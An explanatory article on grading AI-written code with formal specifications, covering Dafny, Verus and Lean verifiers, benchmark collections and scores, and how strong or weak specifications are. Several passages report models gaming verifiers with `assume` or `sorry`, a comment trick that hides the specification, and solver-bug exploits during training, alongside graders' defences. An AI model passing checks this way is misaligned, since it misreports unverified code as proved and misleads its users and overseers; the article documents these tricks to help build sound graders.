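# Which software can be given formal specifications for grading AI-written code

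## What it means to grade code with a formal specification

A formal specification states what a program must do, in a logic that a computer can check code against. A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects claims that code meets its specification. It can determine whether code is correct for every input the specification allows, whereas a test checks only the inputs someone thought to try.

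Formal verification goes back to the 1960s. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) recounts that the expert labour it demands has confined it to a narrow set of high-stakes components, such as operating system kernels, compilers and cryptography. Language models have made wider use more likely, because they can write the proof as well as the code. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave the name vericoding to producing code together with a machine-checked proof that it meets a given formal specification. Vericoding still needs a specification to start from, so how widely code can be graded this way depends on how much software can be given one.

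### A worked example

The program below is written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. It finds the largest number in an array, which is a row of values numbered from zero.

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  ghost var w := 0;
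  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant 0 <= w < i && a[w] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m {
      m := a[i];
      w := i;
    }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The top line gives the method's name and types. The method takes an array `a` of integers and returns an integer `m`. The `requires` line is a precondition, a condition the inputs must meet before the code runs. Here the array must have at least one element. The caller has to guarantee this, and the code may then rely on it. Without the precondition, Dafny would reject the program at `m := a[0]`, since an empty array has no element 0. A University of Maryland lesson shows the same error in a similar program that finds the minimum instead of the maximum.

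The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must be true of the result when the method returns. `==>` means "implies", so the `forall` line requires that, for every whole number k, if k is a position in the array, then the element there is at most `m`. The `exists` line requires that some element equals `m`, and it is easy to leave out. A University of Utah course file has the same method with only the `forall` line, which a program that returned the largest element plus one would satisfy. A version in DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs on Hugging Face, avoids the problem by returning the largest element's position instead of its value and requiring that position to be inside the array.

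The lines above the opening brace are the specification. It is a full functional specification because exactly one value of `m` satisfies it for each non-empty array. It does not say how to find that value.

Below the brace, `m` holds the largest element so far and `i` the next position to examine. The loop is the hard part to verify, because the proof has to cover arrays of every length and the verifier can't simply step through each pass. It instead uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds when the loop begins and again after every pass. (More generally, an invariant can be a condition on every reachable state of a system.) The proof then needs only three short arguments.

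On entry, `i` is 1, `m` is `a[0]` and `w` is 0. The precondition guarantees `1 <= a.Length`. The only position below 1 is 0, and `a[0]` is at most itself.

Suppose the invariants hold and the loop makes another pass. If `a[i]` is greater than `m`, the code sets `m` to `a[i]`, which is larger than the old `m` and therefore larger than everything before it. Otherwise, `m` stays the same. In both cases, the claim about the positions below `i` now also holds for position `i`, so the code can safely add one to `i`.

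The loop ends when `i < a.Length` is false. The invariant also gives `i <= a.Length`, so `i` must equal `a.Length`. The postconditions follow from substituting `a.Length` for `i` in the other two invariants, and `w` is the position that must exist under the last `ensures` line.

The variable `w` records where the current maximum was found, and only the proof uses it. Programmers call code like this ghost code, and the compiler removes it before the program runs. The compiler also removes the `requires`, `ensures` and `invariant` lines, leaving an ordinary short loop.

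The reasoning has a standard notation, which Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced. The Hoare triple `P {Q} R` means that if the condition P is true before the program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. For the array maximum, P is the precondition, Q the body and R the two postconditions together. Hoare's rule for loops is the argument just given, in general form:

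```
if    P ∧ B {S} P
then  P {while B do S} ¬B ∧ P
```

Here B is the loop's condition, S its body and P the invariant. If one pass through the body preserves P whenever B holds, then P still holds when the loop ends, and B is false. Hoare pointed out that the triple is conditional on the program finishing, so a loop that runs forever satisfies any postcondition. Dafny rules out such loops by requiring a quantity that shrinks with each pass and cannot fall below zero. In this case it is `a.Length - i`, which Dafny infers automatically.

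### A grading run

Bursuc and colleagues describe a fairly typical run. Someone fixes the specification in advance. The task file contains the method's signature, its `requires` and `ensures` lines, and any definitions they use, but leaves the body blank. The model fills in the code and whatever the proof needs, such as invariants, ghost variables and auxiliary lemmas. A script pastes the model's text into the original file, so the model cannot edit the specification. The script then searches the text for known ways to bypass the proof and runs the verifier. If the search finds none and the verifier accepts the file, the model passes. Otherwise, it receives the error messages and tries again, with up to five attempts on most tasks.

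A grader has to check for ways around the proof because models do use them. These languages all let programmers leave part of a proof unfinished while they work. In Dafny and in Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language, the command `assume` makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. The Verus guide gives the example of `assume(false)`, after which the verifier accepts that 2 + 2 is 5. A model that put this line at the top of `Max` could return 7 for every array and pass. In Lean, the word `sorry` similarly stands in for a missing proof. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) told models in the prompt not to use such devices, but found them doing it anyway. Bursuc and colleagues also guarded against a subtler trick, though they never saw a model try it, in which the model opens a comment in one hole and closes it in a later one, so that the specification in between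 becomes part of the comment.

Lean offers a better defence than searching for forbidden words. The Lean reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with those that may be malicious, and recommends checking them with a tool named comparator. The grader writes a challenge file that contains the theorem to prove, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The model submits a solution file, which comparator builds in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine. Comparator checks that the theorem and every definition it depends on match the challenge exactly, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms (statements taken as true without proof). Several independently written checkers can then check the proof itself.

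The usual alternative is to run the program on hidden tests, which are inputs the model has not seen, and compare the outputs with the right answers. Suppose a model's program for finding the largest element of an array starts with `m := 0` and `i := 0` instead of `m := a[0]` and `i := 1`. It gives the right answer for every array that contains a positive number, but returns 0 for an array such as −3, −5. A test suite catches the mistake only if it includes an all-negative array. The verifier will reject the program whatever invariants the model supplies, because the postcondition is false for such arrays.

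Tests also have to stay secret. Bursuc and colleagues withhold them because a model that has access to the tests can easily write code that passes only those tests. A specification that captures what its author wanted can be shown to the model, because any program that satisfies it for every input does what the author wanted.

Grading with a formal specification also has drawbacks. As Zhao and colleagues stress, a correct program fails if it is missing an invariant, so the grade measures skill at proof as well as skill at programming. The grade also doesn't reflect anything the specification leaves out. The specification for `Max`, for example, doesn't cover speed. Bubble sort and the much faster merge sort can both satisfy a specification of sorting, so Zhao and colleagues had a language model judge whether each verified program used the algorithm that the task asked for. Some of the Lean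 tasks in Bursuc and colleagues' collection also include hidden tests to run after the proof has been accepted.

### Solvers and proof assistants

Verifiers come in two main families, and the difference matters a good deal for what a model has to write.

Dafny and Verus rely on an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, an automatic logic engine. The verifier turns the annotated program into logical formulas, roughly one for each of the arguments above, and passes them to the solver, usually Z3. The solver searches for values that would make a formula false. If it shows that none exist, that part of the proof is done.

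The model therefore writes ordinary code, invariants and an occasional hint. The University of Utah file has an example of a hint. A method builds an array of the numbers from −n to n − 1 and calls `Max` on it, and the verifier must prove that the result is at least n − 1. This follows from applying the `forall` postcondition to the last position, but the proof fails until the programmer adds a line that mentions that position, which gives the solver the value of k to try.

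A rejection from such a tool is ambiguous. The introductory guide to Dafny gives two main causes: either the code and the specification disagree, or they agree but the solver could not prove it. Some failures of the second kind are unavoidable, because no procedure can decide every formula a programmer might write. On a hard formula, the solver may run forever or return "unknown".

Dafny's basic integers have no upper limit, but Rust's have a fixed size, so Verus requires a proof that no calculation overflows. For example, the Verus guide has a function that multiplies a signed 8-bit integer by eight through three doublings. That type only holds values from −128 to 127, so Verus rejects the function until a precondition restricts the input to the range from −16 to 15. Proofs also have to convert between machine integers and mathematical ones, and Zhao and colleagues note that a missing conversion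 can make a proof fail even when its reasoning is sound.

Lean and Rocq (until recently Coq) are proof assistants, in which someone writes out the proof and a small core program, the kernel, checks each step. In Lean, the array maximum would be an ordinary function, and its specification would be a separate theorem about that function. The proof is usually a script of tactics, commands that transform what remains to be proved until nothing is left. For `Max`, the script might unfold the function's definition, use induction on the positions examined, split on whether `a[i]` exceeds `m`, and cite library lemmas about inequalities. The tactics produce a complete proof in Lean's core language and the kernel checks that proof, so a bug in a tactic cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. Some tactics also automate parts of the proof, such as `omega`, which handles routine integer arithmetic. But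 the model must supply much more of the argument itself. According to Tan, it must often search through tactics, select lemmas and keep track of the current hypotheses.

Zhao and colleagues could compare these burdens directly because they wrote matching specifications of 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. They sorted the errors that Gemini-3 Flash, a Google model from December 2025, made over 15 rounds of repair. In Dafny, the model soon fixed its syntax and type errors and spent the remaining rounds on the logic. In Verus, it was still making syntax and type errors in the last round. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that do not exist. Its success rate was highest in Dafny and lowest in Lean. A pass or fail therefore reflects the language as well as the difficulty of the program, which makes grades hard to compare across tools.

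### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for its guarantee to hold. For `Max` in Dafny, this includes the translation into formulas, the solver and, once somebody runs the program, the compiler. Dafny's solver, Z3, is a very large piece of software with a known history of bugs, whereas Lean has a small kernel. Zhao and colleagues give this as their main reason for continuing to work on Lean despite the lower success rates.

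Verus has had more scrutiny than most tools. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large part of Verus's type system is sound, with a proof checked in Rocq. The proof does not cover the Verus program itself, though, and Verus relies on unproved assumptions about how common Rust libraries behave. Programmers can add more assumptions by marking a function `external_body`, which makes Verus accept the function's preconditions and postconditions and ignore its body. This is common for input and output.

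In Lean, trusting a proof about a program means trusting only the kernel, but trusting the compiled program to behave as proved also means trusting the compiler. The Lean manual lists several things that could still be wrong even after the strictest check with comparator, including a fault in the sandbox, a bug shared by all the checkers, and a human mistake in the challenge file. Hoare argued in 1969 that the compiler and hardware must also be proved correct before confidence in a program is limited only by "the reliability of the electronics".

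An ordinary programmer has little reason to worry about bugs in the solver, but they are probably a greater risk when training a model against a verifier. Training rewards whatever the verifier accepts, and a very large number of attempts may trigger a bug that no honest user would ever hit.

### Three senses of "can be specified"

None of this shows whether the specification was the right one. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) treats whether a program meets its specification and whether the specification matches its purpose as entirely separate questions. Hoare likewise claimed that his method works on the condition that the user's intentions "can be described rigorously". That condition includes at least three others, and software can meet some of them without meeting the rest.

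The requirement has to be expressible in logic. People agree about whether nearly any photograph has a cat in it, but a program that picks out those photographs can't be given a formal specification today because nobody knows how to define a cat in terms of pixel values. A larger budget would not obviously change that.

Someone must have the resources to write the specification. Web browsers, for example, fail this condition. Long published standards define how a browser must treat a page, browser makers largely accept them, and much of their content could be translated into logic rule by rule, but the work would be too great. Even a single statement can take a lot of work. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a theorem of the mathematician Peter Scholze in Lean. A team of experts needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem, before proving any of it, even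 though its mathematical meaning was already exact. This condition is also the one most likely to change as tools improve.

Finally, people have to agree that the requirement is the right one. A program that ranks patients for donated kidneys could use a points formula that a competent programmer could formalise in an afternoon. A verifier can then prove that the program computes the formula, which is useful, but no proof about the code can settle whether years on the waiting list should count for more than expected years of life. If people disagree about that, the grade measures only whether the program uses the weights that one side chose.

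Even the array maximum involved a small decision of this kind. The precondition excludes the empty array, but another author might have wanted the program to return an error value or zero in that case. A program written for that author could fail this specification.

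## What kinds of program the verified-code benchmarks contain

Most programs in the verified-code benchmarks are much like `Max`. They take some numbers, a list or a string, compute one answer and stop. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 189 Lean tasks, is typical. In one task, a function removes the element at position k from an array. The postcondition requires the result to be one element shorter, with everything before position k unchanged and everything after it moved down by one place. The median program in *VERINA* is nine lines long and the longest is 38.

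### Where the tasks came from

Many of these tasks began as ordinary programming exercises that researchers had collected to grade models with tests. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems, MBPP has 974 and APPS has 10,000. LeetCode and Codeforces, two websites where programmers practise and compete, supplied many more. Grading by tests works best on a function that always returns the same output for a given input, because the grader can compare that output with a stored answer. Programs that wait for a user, query a live database or depend on the time of day are much harder to grade this way, so these collections contain few of them. A postcondition also relates an output to an input, so the exercises could become verification tasks without changing their form.

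CLEVER (2025) restates 161 of the HumanEval problems in Lean, leaving out three because of limits in Lean and its libraries. HumanEval-Verus restates problems from the same set in Verus. FVAPPS has 4,715 Lean tasks, which an automated pipeline of language models produced from APPS. Ye and colleagues point out that nobody checked these tasks by hand. VERINA combines 49 MBPP problems, 59 programs from a set of textbook-style Dafny exercises called Clover, and 81 submissions from a verification course whose students could take problems from sites such as LeetCode. DafnyBench's 782 programs come from GitHub, Clover and a Dafny version of MBPP. These sets overlap a good deal, so high scores on several of them are not independent evidence.

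Programming puzzles also suit formal specification because the right answer is often much easier to define than to find. One VERINA task is to compute the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the largest number of elements one can keep, in their original order, so that each is larger than the one before. The postcondition, which appears in Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, forms every subsequence, keeps the increasing ones, and requires the result to be the greatest of their lengths. This method would be too slow for a practical program, since a list of 40 numbers has more than a trillion subsequences, but a specification doesn't have to be fast.

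The limits of the tools narrow the selection further. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) kept a detailed record of this when they built *VeriContest*, a set of 1,006 LeetCode and Codeforces problems in Rust with Verus specifications. They screened 3,106 LeetCode problems and ended up with 722. Across both sites, they excluded 2,294 problems before attempting a proof:

- 1,019 needed features that Verus or their pipeline did not support, such as floating-point arithmetic.
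- 897 needed complex data structures, such as priority queues.
- 200 were database, shell or concurrency tasks.
- 178 relied on structures that LeetCode keeps hidden.

The team dropped another 354 problems because a coding agent with human help could not finish the proof in the time allowed. The part most often left unproved was that a step-by-step method always reaches the best possible answer. No category of dropped problems is for those whose correct answer the team could not define. But the screening did make the set easier, raising the share of LeetCode problems rated "easy" from 26% to 40%.

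### Contests, security code and Rocq libraries

The 154 tasks in *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) come from VerifyThis, an annual program verification contest whose challenges are each meant to fill a 90-minute session. The model receives an English description, often with pseudocode, and must write the specification as well as the code and proof. It passes if the verifier reports no errors, so it can pass with a specification that requires very little of the code.

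*VeriBench*, by Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026), has the widest range of subjects. It consists of 884 tasks in which a model turns a Python program into a Lean program with theorems and proofs. Of these, 460 concern computer security and 282 come from 14 fields such as aerospace, medical devices and compilers. The rest are HumanEval problems, introductory exercises, classical algorithms and functions from Python's standard library.

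The programs vary less than their subjects. Most of the security tasks pair a vulnerable version of a function with a safe one. In an example from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* launch page, one function copies bytes into a buffer without checking that they fit, and the other stops with an error if they don't. The theorem that separates them states that whenever the copy succeeds, the source is no longer than the destination. This is a serious kind of security bug, but the program is still a short function on lists. Miranda and colleagues likewise reduced each standard-library routine to a single function with no links to other modules.

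The Rocq collections contain pieces of much larger software. *Rango* (2024) introduced CoqStoq, a collection of 196,929 theorems and their proofs from open-source projects on GitHub, with 10,396 of the theorems in the test set. According to *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), CoqStoq's subjects include compiler verification and formalised mathematics. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) used proofs from two smaller Rocq projects: 187 about Haskell's base library and 579 from Verdi, a project for implementing and verifying distributed systems. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled *VeriSoftBench* for Lean in a similar way, from 500 theorems in open-source verification projects.

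Each task in these sets is one theorem from a project whose code and definitions already exist. The model proves the theorem and writes no program. Some of the theorems are pure mathematics, and others are small steps towards a result about a large system. CoqStoq is good evidence that people have specified compilers, but a high score on it would be weak evidence that a model could write a correct compiler.

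| Collection | Language | Size | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Dafny | 782 programs | Mixed programs from GitHub and earlier exercise sets |
| Verus-Bench | Rust (Verus) | 150 tasks | Existing Rust programs that need proofs |
| HumanEval-Verus | Rust (Verus) | up to 164 tasks | Short functions on numbers, lists and strings |
| CLEVER | Lean | 161 tasks | The same HumanEval functions |
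| VERINA | Lean | 189 tasks | Short functions, some from coding interviews and contests |
| FVAPPS | Lean | 4,715 tasks | Programming puzzles with machine-written specifications |
| VeriContest | Rust (Verus) | 1,006 tasks | Competition puzzles, with a median of 33 lines of code |
| AlgoVeri | Dafny, Verus, Lean | 77 tasks | Textbook algorithms and data structures |
| VerifyThisBench | Seven tools | 154 tasks | Contest challenges for verification experts |
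| VeriBench | Lean, from Python | 884 tasks | Security examples, functions from specialist industries, exercises |
| CoqStoq test set | Rocq | 10,396 theorems | Theorems about compilers, mathematics and other subjects |

### The 2025 vericoding benchmark by source

The vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues has 12,504 specifications, partly because it includes several of the other sets. The team used language models to translate most problems between Dafny, Verus and Lean. For their experiments, they used the 10,868 specifications that compiled, had the right format and met their quality criteria.

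Both totals count each translation separately. Excluding FVAPPS, which exists only in Lean, the benchmarks contain roughly 2,400 distinct problems. More than half of the 10,868 specifications come from APPS, directly or through FVAPPS.

The last three columns below give the percentage of tasks that at least one of nine models solved in 2025.

| Source | Specifications | Left after checks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
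|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVAPPS | 4,715 | 4,006 | – | – | 41.8 |
| APPS (test problems) | 2,237 | 1,889 | 83.0 | 38.8 | 38.5 |
| NumPy documentation, as Hoare triples | 1,872 | 1,787 | 77.9 | 55.8 | 7.6 |
| DafnyBench | 1,811 | 1,323 | 71.9 | 34.8 | 34.1 |
| VerifiedCogen | 516 | 516 | 95.9 | 77.9 | 44.2 |
| VERINA | 503 | 502 | 87.3 | 46.8 | 25.4 |
| HumanEval | 487 | 484 | 93.2 | 26.1 | 8.1 |
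| Big-number arithmetic | 186 | 186 | 48.4 | 4.8 | 12.9 |
| NumPy documentation, simple form | 177 | 175 | 75.9 | 37.9 | 52.5 |
| **All** | **12,504** | **10,868** | **82.2** | **44.3** | **26.8** |

NumPy is a Python library for array calculations, and VerifiedCogen is a set of Verus programs from JetBrains Research. The Lean total excludes FVAPPS, which Bursuc and colleagues kept separate because its weaker specifications allow more trivial solutions.

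These first scores, usually quoted as 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean, are higher than any single model achieved. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in Dafny, solving 67.5% of the tasks, and GPT-5 did best in Verus (30.9%) and Lean (17.9%).

The team wrote the big-number tasks themselves, as simplified versions of 13 functions common in cryptography. One adds two binary numbers, each written as a list of zeros and ones. Its specification defines the whole number that such a list represents and requires the result to represent the sum of the inputs. That takes only a few lines, but a short specification can still leave a lot to prove. The big-number tasks were the hardest in both Dafny and Verus, even though models had ten attempts at each instead of five.

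The way a specification is written can matter as much as the program it describes. In Lean, models solved 52.5% of the small NumPy set and 7.6% of the large one, although both describe functions from the same library. The large set uses a Lean feature for Hoare triples, and Bursuc and colleagues think the score was low probably because the feature was new at the time.

### AlgoVeri

Zhao and colleagues argue that easy tasks inflated the vericoding scores. They also object to using that benchmark to compare languages, because a task may require full correctness in one language and little more than that array accesses stay in bounds in another. AlgoVeri, their set of 77 textbook algorithms with matching specifications in all three languages, addresses both complaints. Experts wrote and reviewed the specifications by hand.

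The problems include sorting, heaps, balanced trees, shortest paths, maximum flow through a network, and Gaussian elimination (a method for solving systems of linear equations). For optimization problems, the specification defines what makes an answer best overall, without relying on the recursive formula a programmer would normally use to compute that answer.

In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of tasks on which the verifier accepted the model's program. The second is the percentage on which the program also passed the language-model judge, which checked for cheating and for the requested algorithm.

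| Model | Runs × repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 × 8 | 49.4 / 42.9 | 14.3 / 11.7 | 23.4 / 11.7 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 1 × 15 | 55.8 / 40.3 | 26.0 / 24.7 | 9.1 / 7.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 × 15 | 41.6 / 30.5 | 7.8 / 6.5 | 5.2 / 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 × 15 | 44.2 / 28.6 | 13.0 / 10.4 | 26.0 / 14.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 × 15 | 32.5 / 29.9 | 13.0 / 13.0 | 6.5 / 6.5 |
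| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 × 15 | 35.1 / 33.8 | 11.7 / 10.4 | 5.2 / 5.2 |
| Devstral-2-123B | 10 × 15 | 33.8 / 18.2 | 14.3 / 13.0 | 6.5 / 6.5 |

Every model did best in Dafny, but whether Verus or Lean came second depended on the model. Gemini-3 Flash did much better in Verus, while the verifier accepted more of GPT-5.3 Codex's programs in Lean. The models also differed in how much they gained from error messages. Gemini's pass rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the repair rounds, whereas GPT-OSS-120B typically stopped improving by the third round.

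Scores were reasonable on sorting and basic data structures, but fell sharply on advanced data structures and graph algorithms. On the hardest graph problems they were close to zero in all three languages. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to properties that concern a whole structure at once. Their example is the red-black tree, which is kept balanced by colouring each node and requiring every path from top to bottom to contain the same number of black nodes. Verifying a rotation, which rearranges a few neighbouring nodes, is fairly easy, but verifying an insertion is much harder because the proof must show that the rule still holds on every path. Graph algorithms often need ghost variables too, for instance to record which nodes the program has visited.

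Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two numbers in each pair the algorithmic fidelity gap. It was about 15 percentage points for Gemini in Dafny and half of the accepted programs for GPT-5.3 Codex in Lean. One cause is that models wrote a simpler algorithm than the task named. For example, some models left path compression out of Union-Find, which tracks which items belong to the same group. Path compression makes later lookups faster without changing any answer.

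The other cause is cheating with `assume` or `sorry`, which a stricter grader would have caught before the judge saw the programs. Zhao and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two causes, so the gap is only an upper limit on how often a properly verified program used the wrong algorithm. Whether a simpler algorithm matters also depends on the user, because the only drawback for someone who just needs correct groups is a slower program.

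### Scores in late 2026

Four of these sets are now solved or nearly solved, at least as proof exercises.

In DafnyBench, a model restores missing proof hints in a finished program. The best score was 68% in June 2024. A year or so later, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89%, and the nine models that Bursuc and colleagues tested together solved 96%.

On VERINA, the best model that Ye and colleagues tested proved 3.6% of programs correct in one attempt, and 22.2% after 64 rounds of feedback. Later in 2025, Harmonic, an AI company that specialises in mathematical reasoning, reported 96.8% for its system Aristotle. That figure includes 160 of the 189 programs (85%) that Aristotle proved met their specifications, and another 23 that it proved did not, because of mistakes in the benchmark's own code or specifications. One program was supposed to return the most frequent numbers in a list, but its specification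 mishandled ties.

The first models to attempt CLEVER solved one of its 161 problems in full. Miranda and colleagues cite 2026 work by Sosso and colleagues in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved nearly all of the problems with feedback from Lean.

Results on VeriContest changed fastest. In the first results, from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of problems but proved 13.8% of the reference programs correct in one attempt. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had translated the programs and specifications into Lean and given them to Claude Opus 5.5 (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). The model proved all 1,325 theorems, covering every problem in the set, in about 35 hours. The median proof cost $1.20.

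Part of that jump came from letting Opus 5.5 run Lean freely and submit each proof up to 40 times, while GPT-5.5 had a single attempt. A fairer comparison uses the benchmark's own Verus format, with about ten rounds of feedback. In that setup, GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% of a representative sample of 200 problems, and Opus 5.5 proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. The Verus reference proofs were already public, so Opus 5.5 may have seen some of them in training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed for it to copy.

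Cheaper models can also do most of this work. Serbanuta and colleagues tried nine models on a sample of ten theorems. GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten at every effort setting for about 40 cents each, and only the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none. VeriContest proofs therefore no longer distinguish most current models.

All four results mainly concern proof, and in three of the sets the model starts with a finished program and its specification. VeriContest also left out problems that an agent and a human working together could not prove in early 2026, so success on it does not imply success on the red-black trees and graph algorithms in AlgoVeri. The published scores for AlgoVeri, FVAPPS and VerifyThisBench come from models of early 2026 or before, and probably understate what current models can do. On VerifyThisBench, the best model of 2025 passed 3.6% of tasks on the first attempt and 9.4% after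 feedback.

VeriBench scores are low for a different reason. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, produced Lean files that all compiled, but its theorems rarely matched the ones human curators wrote for the same program. A language-model judge rated the match at about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct specification for only 57% of problems. Models have improved very quickly at proof, but these results give less reason for confidence that they can choose what to prove.

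### What is missing

Floating-point programs are scarce. Xie and colleagues excluded them. Serbanuta and colleagues still found a floating-point square root in one of the remaining solutions and had to replace it with a whole-number version. They also rewrote text as lists of bytes in 17 problems and replaced hash tables, a standard way of looking up data quickly, with plain lists in two. Everyday Rust code uses floating-point numbers, text and hash tables.

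Verified-code benchmarks contain fewer problems with several acceptable answers than they could. VeriContest originally left out 61 of them because a test suite that stores one answer per input cannot grade them without a specially written judge. A formal specification can easily handle such problems by stating what makes an answer valid. Serbanuta and colleagues included these problems, and Opus 5.5 proved them along with the rest.

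The largest gap is software that does something other than compute an answer and stop. The sets contain almost no programs that run indefinitely and respond to events, share data between threads, read and write real files, communicate with other machines or present a user interface. Few tasks involve writing code that spans several modules. People have specified some such software, however, as Verdi and the compiler proofs in CoqStoq show. Among newer benchmarks, VeruSAGE-Bench covers systems software in Rust, VerusWeave covers concurrent code, and Vero and SWE-Proof are meant to be closer to ordinary software projects.

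Results have so far been worse on real codebases than on puzzles. Tan built Dalek-Bench from a project to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses. The benchmark's tasks are Lean proofs that depend on definitions spread across the project. Tan's preliminary results from May 2026 were weak, although they predate the models that solved VeriContest.

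## Whether a specification pins down the intended behaviour

High scores on these benchmarks mean little if the specifications are wrong, and several of the benchmarks contain many wrong specifications. Some of these specifications accept programs that do the wrong thing, others reject every possible program, and a few allow only a single answer that differs from the one the author intended.

### Strong, weak, vacuous and infeasible

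Take a specification with precondition P and postcondition Q. For an input x that satisfies P, the outputs it allows form a set:

```
A(x) = { y : Q(x, y) }
```

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) classify specifications by the size of this set. A specification is strong if it has at least one valid input and A(x) contains exactly one output for every valid input. It is weak if A(x) contains several outputs for some valid input, and infeasible if A(x) is empty for some valid input. It is vacuous if no input satisfies P at all. Small changes to the specification of `Max` produce all four kinds:

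| Change to the specification of `Max` | What it then allows | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the largest element | Strong |
| Delete the `exists` line | Any number at least as large as the largest element | Weak |
| Delete the `requires` line | Nothing for the empty array | Infeasible |
| Add `requires a.Length < 0` | No valid input | Vacuous |
| Replace `a[k] <= m` with `a[k] >= m` | Only the smallest element | Strong, but wrong |

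Any program passes a vacuous specification, because no input can make it fail, but no program that always finishes can pass an infeasible one. Collections of verified Dafny code therefore avoid infeasible specifications, since each verified program shows that its specification can be met. Lean benchmarks often lack this evidence. CLEVER, for example, came with complete correctness proofs for only four of its 161 problems, so nobody had shown that the other specifications could be met.

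### Soundness and completeness

These four terms describe a specification on its own. Whether it matches what people wanted is another matter. Let I(x) be the set of outputs that the author would accept for x. The specification is sound if it allows all of them, and complete if it allows nothing else:

```
sound:     every output in I(x) is in A(x)
complete:  every output in A(x) is in I(x)
```

Lahiri (2024) uses the terms in much the same way in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, and estimates both from examples of right and wrong outputs. Lahiri points out that no algorithm can settle whether a specification matches what people intend, because they express their intent in ordinary language.

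If every input has one right answer, a sound and complete specification must be strong. But a strong specification can still be wrong, as in the last row of the table. For example, one task description in CLEVER asks for the largest prime in a list, but the reference specification selects the smallest. Another reference specification reverses the shift in a cipher, so it describes decrypting a message instead of encrypting it.

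A weak specification can also be right. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a Dafny method that returns the elements two arrays have in common. The specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays and forbids repeats. For the arrays 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, it allows the right answer, [4, 5], but also allows [4] or an empty result. Human reviewers had still labelled it strong. Changing one "implies" to "if and only if" fixes this. The corrected specification is still technically weak, since it allows both [4, 5] and [5, 4], but this is fine because nobody asked for a particular order.

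Sometimes only the looser specification can be satisfied. One CLEVER task asks for a root of an odd-degree polynomial, and its function must return a rational number. The English description seems to ask for an exact root, but no function can always return one, because some of these polynomials, such as x³ + 2, have a real root but no rational root. The reference specification accepts any number close enough to a root.

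### Comparing two programs

A LeetCode task about ladders shows how weak a specification can be. The method receives the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step that a climber can take. It should return the smallest number of rungs to add so that no step is too long. The preconditions are sensible: there is at least one rung, the heights are positive and increasing, and the longest step is at least 1. The only postcondition is that the result isn't negative, so Dafny accepts this program:

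```
method AddMinimumRungs(rungs: array<int>, dist: int) returns (result: int)
  // preconditions as above
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Silva and colleagues' tool, also called DafnyCert, found this program automatically. It makes many altered copies of the original program, known as mutants, and keeps those that still verify. A surviving mutant may compute the same answers as the original, in which case it doesn't show that the specification is weak. The tool therefore runs both programs on up to 200 valid inputs and looks for a difference. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0. Both programs satisfy the specification, so A(x) has at least two members.

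A strong specification would not be much longer. A gap of g between neighbouring rungs (or between the floor and the lowest rung) needs (g − 1)/d extra rungs, rounded down, where d is the longest step. The postcondition could require the result to equal the sum of this quantity over all the gaps.

To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert writes a short program that calls the method twice on the same input, and asks Dafny to prove that the results are equal. Dafny reasons about a call from the method's specification alone, without looking at its body. The proof therefore succeeds only if the specification leaves no choice:

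```
P(x) ∧ Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂)  ⇒  y₁ = y₂
```

The idea comes from *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,389 Dafny problems, mostly from LeetCode. Its version checks that any value satisfying the postcondition equals the program's actual output. In three older collections, the specifications passed this check for 76% of DafnySynthesis (which contains the shared-elements method), 61% of Clover and 43% of DafnyBench.

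The true shares of strong specifications are probably higher, because a strong specification can fail the check when the solver can't find the proof. For instance, Zeng and colleagues judged a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array to be underspecified, and repaired it by requiring the array's length to stay the same. But Dafny arrays already have a fixed length, so the new line rules out nothing and only gives the solver a fact that the check had failed to supply.

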